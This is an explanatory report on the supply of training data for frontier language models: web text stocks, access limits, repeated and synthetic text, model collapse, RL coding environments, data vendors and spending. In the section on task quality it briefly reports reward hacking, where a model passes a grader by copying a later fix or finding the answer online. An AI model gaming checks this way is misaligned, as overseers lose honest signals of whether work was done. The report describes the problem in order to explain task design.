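Epoch AI lists OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion training tokens, which would change the picture if it were right, but gives no basis for the number. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token. Dividing the training compute in Epoch AI's table by six times 5.1 billion gives 160 trillion, so Epoch AI seems to have calculated its figure from estimated compute. If so, the figure would count any compute spent on reinforcement learning as compute spent training on text.

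The companies with the most compute generally publish no token counts, so any estimate of their token use has to be based on compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. At the balanced ratio, a run of that size needs only about 18 trillion tokens. But Xiaomi used 48 trillion tokens to train a model that uses 15 billion weights per token, or 3,200 tokens for each weight in use. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 230 trillion tokens, not far below the central estimate of the entire stock.

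This helps explain why forecasters can disagree about the same supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting a hard limit on data. At the balanced ratio, 125 times the compute needs about 11 times the text, which would take a developer from 18 trillion tokens to about 200 trillion. That leaves some room below 300 trillion, but a developer who overtrains as heavily as Xiaomi would have none.

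### Have developers already met a limit?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the growing scarcity of high-quality human data as a reason for trying to learn more from each token. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, less than half as many as Alibaba had used a few months earlier. This suggests that Moonshot meant a shortage of good text, since more text was evidently available.

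The slowing growth of disclosed training sets may also be a sign that human-written text is running out. Those disclosed for 2026 contain between 32 trillion and 48 trillion tokens, in the upper half of the range that Villalobos and colleagues' percentages imply for Common Crawl. At about that size, a developer who relies on Common Crawl would have to repeat text, collect more of the web or generate text with a model. But the slowdown could have other explanations. Most developers who publish token counts have less compute than the leading American companies, and many have moved effort into post-training, where more web text helps little.

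DeepSeek's figures are evidence against a hard limit on the supply of training text. The company used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 and more than twice as many for V4. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, it filtered automatically generated pages out of its web data. This points to a more gradual problem, since the web can grow without the amount of human writing in it growing too.

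Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Announced plans show little sign of a reversal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists planned compute investments of $65 billion by Meta and $500 billion by OpenAI. Companies disclose too little about their data budgets for a proper comparison, but no plausible data budget is near those amounts.

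This evidence fits a growing shortage of the best public text better than exhaustion. Developers have had good reasons to look for other data, but no disclosed training set comes close to the central estimate of how much text exists.

### Who can still obtain the text

The estimates of the stock include web pages whose owners do not want AI companies to use them. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) not to collect certain pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, though reputable companies generally say they comply.

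*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind widely used training collections, including C4, a filtered set of Common Crawl pages. In one year, new robots.txt rules put at least 5% of C4's tokens completely off limits. For its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service, which are harder for a program to read, restricted crawling on sites that supplied 45% of C4's text. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains.

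The sites that developers value most, such as newspapers, are thus the most restricted. The restrictions also affect newcomers more than established companies. A company that copied a site before the rules changed may still have the old pages, whereas a new competitor has to pay, ask permission or do without.

Some owners of text will sell access to it. OpenAI signed an agreement with News Corp in May 2024 that the Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years, and Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Such deals add little to the total volume of text available. An archive of ten million articles of a thousand tokens each would hold 10 billion tokens, or one part in 30,000 of the estimated stock. The buyer mainly gets well-edited or recent text and a lower risk of being sued.

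Copyright law makes human-written text more expensive to use, but the main American rulings of 2025 did not cut off the supply. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. At 100,000 words each, those books contain around 60 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the estimated stock. The settlement was three times the $500 million that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the compute cost of a frontier training run.

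Other judges may well decide differently. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour in a similar case, but he wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances because it could damage the market for the original works. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that how scarce text is depends on the domain and the developer. Money explains much of the difference, since a large company can afford to license archives, scan books and survive a lawsuit, while a university or a small open project usually cannot. Limits on access are therefore more likely to reduce the number of organisations that can build a frontier model than to stop the richest from building one. They also make text a better source of competitive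 advantage, because rivals can no longer assume they can download whatever the leader used.

### Data outside the public web

If public text ran out, non-public data would remain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens and messaging services hold a similar amount. Adding both to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens.

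Even this would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Developers are also unlikely to get most of it. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, the average quality is probably lower than on the open web, and competing companies control the platforms. A company that owns a platform has an advantage only with the text on that platform.

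Images and video are easier to obtain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and of video at 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. They judge this too little to prevent a bottleneck, and it is still unclear how much training on video improves a model's reasoning about text. Developers nevertheless use large amounts of visual data. Tramel records that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier model further on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, nearly as many as the earlier model had been trained on.

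Conversations with users are another large source of text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the estimated number of good-quality words in Common Crawl. Models wrote these words, so their value depends on how well models learn from synthetic text. Users' messages are new human writing, but they raise the same privacy problems as other private text.

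Paying people to write replacement text is feasible only on a small scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Commissioned data makes sense for particular skills, where a small amount can have a large effect.

A developer could also keep the text fixed and enlarge only the network. Scaling laws commonly express a model's loss as E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Adding weights reduces the middle term, but the last term stays the same until the developer finds more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, larger networks could deliver gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in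 balanced compute before progress levelled off. That is nearly three years of scaling at the recent growth rate of about 5x a year. This approach would produce very large models that are expensive to run, which developers have been overtraining to avoid.

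## Can repeated and synthetic text replace new human text?

Repeated and synthetic text can only partly replace new human text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text, but the benefit of further repetition soon shrinks. Synthetic text helps most when developers mix it with human text or can check it automatically. The controlled experiments all use models far smaller than those at the frontier.

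### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion weights, to measure how much extra epochs help. After four epochs on 44 billion tokens, the largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

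They express the results as effective data, D′, which is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one) and R* is a constant of about 15, fitted to the experiments. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula from a geometric sum, in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. With R* at 15, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before it.

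Four passes include three repeats, so the effective data is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 3.7 times the size of the text. Forty passes raise it to 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15)), or about 14.9 times. Going from four passes to forty therefore takes ten times the compute but gives only about four times as much effective data, and more passes can never raise the total above 16 times the size of the text. By this formula, the three- to fivefold benefit that Villalobos and colleagues assumed takes about three to six passes.

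The formula is flawed because it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones trained for 44 passes, deteriorated partway through training, and the formula badly underestimates their final loss.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. At around 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the models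 grew.

They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. They estimate by extrapolation that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the average of infinitely many, infinitely large models. That figure is a theoretical limit. Some of the gain is achievable in practice, since a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

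More recent measurements suggest that repeated text loses its value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared training on repeated text with training on new text, using models of 23 million to 361 million weights. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one, which agrees with the earlier work. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five passes at 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. The 2023 formula predicts that this drop takes about 25 passes. In roughly a quarter of the cases they could compare, repetition left the model worse than a single pass through the same text.

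The best number of passes also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million weights to 4 for one of 2 billion. It barely changed when the amount of text grew in step with the model. This is a problem for a developer who has used up the available text and hopes to keep improving by enlarging the model. But Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend might allow more passes.

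### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest method is to rewrite existing pages. A developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content as an encyclopaedia article, say, or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. The public dataset Nemotron-CC involved rewriting two trillion tokens, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

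A model can also write new material, such as textbooks, from its own knowledge. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took random keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters on them, with definitions, examples and exercises. With less source material, the model can make more mistakes and repeat itself more. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that when Claude was asked for short stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria.

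The third method is to have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the answers that pass a check. If the problem is a software bug, the check can be the project's test suite. The model can also write extra tests, which is usually easier than fixing the bug.

Checking a model's answers adds information that generation alone does not. A model's unaided output is a sample of what it has already learned, including its mistakes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. Training a new model on all its answers would mean using nine wrong ones for every right one, while a perfect check would leave only the right ones. The check identifies which answers are correct, which the first model could not do reliably. Confirming an answer that had a 10% chance of being right provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information.

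Imperfect checks are much less useful on hard problems. If a check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, 69% of the answers it accepts will be right when the model succeeds 10% of the time, but only 17% will be right when it succeeds 1% of the time. So a developer needs the most reliable checks for problems at the edge of its model's ability, which are the ones it most wants to train on. If the model never solves a problem, filtering yields no right answers.

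*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data did substantially better than unchecked data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset.

This method suits mathematics and code much better than experimental science, where testing a claim often requires an experiment. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that published papers do not make up for this limitation, because they report results and leave out most of the failed attempts and changes of plan that led to them.

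### Mixing synthetic and natural text

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. With the larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages gave no speed-up, and training only on textbooks did clearly worse than training on web text. The best share of rewritten pages settled at about 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

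The 5- to 10-fold gain probably overstates what a frontier developer would get, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered. Rewriting turns messy pages into clear prose, which provides some of the same benefit as good filtering, so a developer that already filters carefully has less to gain.

Niklaus and colleagues used a tougher baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them natural and half rewritten in a particular format. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 13.8 to 15.3. Tables, question-and-answer lists, and tutorials also beat the baseline, but most older rewriting methods, such as paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia, did not. Natural text was still necessary, since the score for tutorials fell from 14.3 to 12.3 without it.

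The quality of the generating model mattered surprisingly little. A generator with 27 billion weights produced no better training data than one with 1 billion. In another comparison, only 68% of one generator's mathematical word problems had complete solutions, but its output made better training data than the tidier problems from another generator, which all followed much the same template. In broad pre-training, variety can evidently matter more than correctness, so checking the data is less important there than when training a model to solve hard problems.

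The most useful result for the supply of text is that a mix of good web text and rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0, while good text alone scored 11.8. If rewriting can make a good part of the web text that developers now discard usable, the supply can grow without new human writing.

These gains were uneven across skills. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come from matching the benchmarks' format.

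They also found that scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mix, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The two teams used different rewriting formats and natural text, and Kang and colleagues chose their mix by loss instead of benchmark scores. It is also unclear how the best share changes with model size. Kang and colleagues' trends suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite from runs of about a trillion tokens, with the best share rising from 12.5% for a model of 3 billion weights to 25% for one of 6 billion. But 25% was the highest share tried for the larger model, so its optimum could be higher.

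In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much rewriting helps a developer who has run out of text. They used 200 million tokens of real web text to train a model with 300 million weights. A stronger model rewrote each document up to 32 times, and they tuned the mix of real and rewritten text and the number of training passes. The resulting model was as good as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, but it had almost stopped improving by the 32nd rewrite.

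Each synthetic token helped far less than a real one. Thirty-two rewrites of 164,000 documents, at about 700 tokens each, come to around 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, and they helped only as much as fewer than 100 million real ones would have. A better method split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised the gain to 1.80 times. Both gains may partly reflect knowledge from the stronger model, which had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, although Kim and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain them.

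The contrast between 1.48 and Kang and colleagues' 5 to 10 is smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues measured how much faster a model learns when natural text is plentiful. The 1.48 figure, which is more relevant to a shortage, measures how much scarce text synthetic data can replace.

### Does training on synthetic text make models collapse?

Some researchers worry that synthetic text will damage future models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears from the output first, and then the output gradually narrows until it has little in common with the original data.

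Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly generates 10,000 documents. The probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model, trained only on those documents, cannot learn the fact or pass it on. A fact that appears in one document in ten is almost certain to survive.

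To test this with a language model, Shumailov and colleagues took a small model of 125 million weights and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they had the model generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on. They scored each generation by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34, and later ones trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they also trained every generation on a random 10% of the original articles, the scores worsened only slightly.

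The main experiment is harsh because generated text completely replaces human text after the first generation of models. The models also wrote by searching for the most probable continuation, which tends to remove rare wording. A developer who keeps old copies of the web still has human text to train on and can use a different method to generate text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the more realistic case in which new synthetic data is added to the old data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss rose with each generation. When the stories accumulated alongside the originals, the loss stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also gives later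 models more data, the team also tested fully synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on those still deteriorated, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original text protected the models trained on accumulated data.

They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If data accumulates, generation i makes up only about 1/i of the pool and adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow. If each generation's data replaces the last, each adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit.

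Accumulating data does not prevent all degradation. In a parallel test on images of faces, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. Rare knowledge may disappear from text models in the same way, and this could easily go unnoticed in the average loss.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, the strictest of which counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone. By that standard, even the models trained on data that kept 10% of the original articles collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only for error that keeps getting notably worse over generations. In Kang and colleagues' single-generation experiments, rewritten pages caused no deterioration, but generated textbooks produced some of the patterns that collapse theory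 predicts. On this evidence, collapse is a real danger for developers who discard human text or generate text without source material, but a fairly minor one for those who do neither.

### How far these methods postpone the limit

The estimate of a 300-trillion-token stock of human text already includes the benefit of training on the same text a few times. Further gains have to come from better training methods, rewriting and checked data. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, a 1.48- to 1.80-fold gain from rewriting would delay the date when the stock runs out by only five to eight months. The full 5.17-fold gain that Kim and colleagues estimate would delay it by about 21 months. If the 1.80-fold and 5.17-fold gains could be fully combined by multiplying them, they would move the central estimate of that date from 2028 to about 2030.

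Rewriting discarded pages could add to this. If a fifth of web text is usable now and rewriting made half of the rest usable, the usable stock would triple, which is worth about another 14 months. Rewriting takes too little computing for that to be an obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. At that rate, 1,000 such chips would produce 10 trillion tokens in less than two weeks.

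The supply of human text constrains developers much less in mathematics and code. They can keep producing new material as long as they have suitable problems, reliable checks and enough compute for the attempts. Rewriting existing text mainly helps a model absorb facts and answer questions about a passage. Neither method adds much knowledge of recent events, the results of experiments that nobody has run or things that nobody has written down. Common sense also seems to depend on ordinary human writing, at least in small models.

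All of these dates are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million real tokens, while Xiaomi's largest disclosed training set is about 240,000 times that size. Kang and colleagues say their trends still need testing on models with more than 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. Developers have trained on synthetic text at close to that scale. K2-Horizon's training mix, for example, includes roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. But to measure what the synthetic text contributed, someone would also have to train the same model without it and compare the scores, and that second run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars at frontier scale.

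## What proprietary data do frontier labs buy and build?

Frontier labs buy practice tasks with automatic graders, pay professionals to write and judge examples, and collect records of how people use their products. They spend far less on this data than on compute, but a shortage of good tasks can leave compute underused. Rivals can often buy similar tasks later for less, so purchased data usually gives only a temporary lead. Usage records are harder to get because their owners rarely sell them.

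The studies of past progress largely leave this data out because most of it is used in post-training. Kourabi and Patel (2026) give one reason to think it matters. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If they are right, post-training can sustain progress for more than a model generation. But OpenAI also used much more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) over that period, so we can't tell from this example how much the training tasks contributed.

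### How a model learns from one coding task

An RL environment is a simulated workplace in which a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. One example they give is a code repository (a collection of program files with a record of past changes) that has a failing test. The program might, for instance, run an online shop and sometimes apply a discount twice. The environment's builder copies the version from just before a programmer fixed the bug into an isolated container, along with the software it needs to run.

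The task consists of a prompt and a grader. The prompt describes the bug and asks the model to fix it. The model can open files, run commands, edit code and run tests, using the result of each action to choose the next. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise, it scores 0.

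The model attempts the task several times, and a training method such as GRPO compares the attempts' scores. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The method adjusts the weights to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, with larger adjustments for larger differences from the average. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

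If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that changes the weights, is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is about 15% with eight attempts and 73% with 64. A lab can therefore train on harder tasks by allowing more attempts, but it pays for the compute for every attempt, and at a 2% success rate about 63 of every 64 fail. Very easy tasks also rarely produce mixed groups. With eight attempts, a task with a 98% success rate does so only 15% of the time.

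Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with no successes may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve it without first seeing the answer. Labs also want a range of difficulty, because tasks that are too hard at first become useful as the model improves. A lab might drop a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts would still include both successes and failures, so the more likely reason for dropping it is that the model has more to gain from harder tasks.

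### Why good tasks are hard to make

Public code is the easiest source of coding tasks. SWE-rebench, a public collection described by Kourabi and Patel, started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). Filtering kept changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and an automatic check confirmed that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original number. DeepSeek used a similar number of GitHub tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

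Labs can make more tasks by planting bugs in working code and keeping the bugs that make a test fail. But anyone can do this with public code, so a lab that wants tasks its rivals lack needs private code. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups specifically for their private repositories.

The main quality problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In the online-shop example, the model could copy the programmer's later fix, which might be in the repository's records, or find the solution on the web. One founder told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations". An undetected loophole is worse than a wasted task because it trains the model to cheat. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats in another 2%, half of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating.

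One researcher complained that many sellers of simulated office software use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. The people who write tasks are also difficult to manage, since a lab or its supplier has to check that they are not passing off a language model's work as their own. One founder found recruiting experts easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work.

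Interviewees generally put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. The environment can cost extra. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. If the Slack copy supported 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. OpenAI can reuse the copies to train later models.

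The price of a task is often lower than the cost of training on it. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 of compute on each task. With compute included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If all the $2,000 tasks work, they are cheaper per working task when more than about 41% of the $200 tasks are useless. A lower compute cost would weaken the case for expensive tasks, and Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate.

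Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. A $1,000 task would then cost $4,000 to $5,000, well above Mechanize's estimate of the compute cost. The higher price is about what a vendor could earn by selling the task to four or five labs, so it may just make up for the lost sales.

### Expert-written data and its sellers

Much professional work can't be checked by running tests, as code can. To train a model to write legal advice, for example, a lab can pay lawyers to design realistic cases and write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A second model can then score answers against the rubric. Experts also grade answers themselves or write complete solutions for a model to imitate.

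Expert time is a large part of the cost. Surge AI, a major vendor, recruits through a subsidiary that advertised $75 to $150 an hour in August 2026 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. If two thirds of a task's price goes to the specialist who writes it, $1,000 would buy roughly four to nine hours of their time at those rates.

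Cheap labour can produce bad data. Surge relabelled a Google collection of Reddit posts that workers in India had sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. Some workers had mistaken enthusiastic swearing for anger and sarcasm for love. Surge sells more expensive labelling, so it may have overcounted the errors, but its examples are hard to dispute. A mistaken rubric rewards the wrong answer every time a lab uses it, so errors in rubrics are still a concern, even though variety mattered more than correctness in Niklaus and colleagues' pre-training experiments.

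The largest vendors now have revenues in the billions. Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive claimed annualised revenue of $3 billion, based on $250 million in the latest month. This gross figure includes what Mercor pays its contractors. The figures below come from Contrary Research.

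| Vendor | Latest yearly or annualised revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion, gross | November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Handshake | $1 billion, gross | 2026 |
| micro1 | $500 million, gross | August 2026 |
| Turing | about $300 million | not given |
| Prime Intellect | over $100 million | July 2026 |

These add up to about $6 billion a year, but the total is rough. Surge has published no revenue figure since 2024, and annualised figures are accurate only if recent sales continue for a year. Even past revenue is uncertain for private companies. Contrary Research puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, once a leading vendor, at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it at more than $1.4 billion.

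Developers of general-purpose models provided about 91% of the vendor Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document described by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). They imply that developers paid Mercor about $560 million in six months.

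With so few large customers, a vendor can lose much of its business quickly. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, after which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts. Kourabi and Patel explain that the labs left to keep Meta from learning which data they most wanted. Someone who sees only a lab's orders, and not the finished tasks, can still infer what the lab plans to improve next. Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a breach in 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

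The labs differ in how they buy. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, many of which had no earlier customer, and wants them to compete so that prices fall. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying.

Labs are also building more of this data themselves. This avoids paying a vendor's margin, keeps training priorities confidential and uses their staff's expertise, especially for AI research tasks. OpenAI has been building an in-house team for human-written data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Vendor revenue therefore understates how much labs spend on data.

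### How data budgets compare with compute budgets

No frontier lab publishes a full data budget, so any comparison with compute spending is approximate. Barber and Denain cite a projection, made in 2025, that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI has since raised its forecasts for training and running models, so the actual 2026 figure could be higher. The projection is easy to confuse with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI spent on all research and development in 2025, a figure that The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) takes from the Financial Times.

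Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, a rate of nearly $12 billion a year.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. A $1 billion budget would be about 8% of that $12 billion and 24% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025. The percentages differ so much because compute spending is growing rapidly, and a data budget has to grow as quickly to keep its share. The $1 billion was planned spending, and it covered only environments.

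As another rough check, the vendors' revenues can be compared with spending on research compute, which is a projected $19 billion a year at OpenAI and $12 billion at Anthropic, or $31 billion together. If those two companies had bought everything in the table, the $6 billion would be about a fifth of their spending on research compute. The actual fraction must be lower, unless they also spend heavily with smaller vendors, because Google, Meta, Chinese labs and companies outside AI buy from the vendors in the table too. The head of Turing, who has a commercial interest because his company sells data, puts spending on data at 10% to 20% of spending on compute.

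Labs also record some data costs as compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a lab generates a million practice problems and tests which ones help a model, most of the cost of producing that data is counted in its compute budget.

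If compute is of little use without enough tasks, a shortage of tasks can limit progress even when they make up a small share of spending. Mechanize estimates $2,400 of compute per task, so a lab would need about 417,000 tasks to use $1 billion of compute. That is 17 times the number of GitHub tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. At $200 each, they would cost $83 million. If the lab could find only half of them, it would have no suitable tasks for $500 million of compute, although the missing tasks would have cost just $42 million.

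This example exaggerates the loss, because the lab could make more attempts at its existing tasks or use the compute for pre-training. But extra attempts help less as the model learns to solve those tasks reliably. Data's share of the budget depends on the price of tasks, which can be far below the value of the progress a lab would lose without them.

Barber and Denain report that the supply of tasks is hard to expand at the required quality, which would make it hard for a lab to end a shortage of cheap tasks by buying more. One founder told them this was what limited the company's revenue. Some of their interviewees sell tasks and so benefit if labs believe tasks are scarce. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in June 2026 to $3 billion in November, so the supply can evidently grow fast, though revenue does not measure whether quality kept up. A shortage of tasks probably slows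 the labs down, but it does not look like a fixed limit.

### Usage data and private experiments

Companies can also collect training data from their own customers. When a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, the company that runs the assistant can record the request, the model's edit and whether the programmer kept it. These records show what people want from a model, whereas contractors who invent tasks have to guess. The programmer's decision is also a free but unreliable grade of the edit, since people sometimes keep code with bugs they have not noticed.

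Kourabi and Patel say that user data helped the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources. A company needs a popular product to collect this data. Google has an unusual advantage because hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and maps. In January 2026, they expected Google to train its Gemini models on this behaviour eventually, but thought politics would be a greater obstacle than technology.

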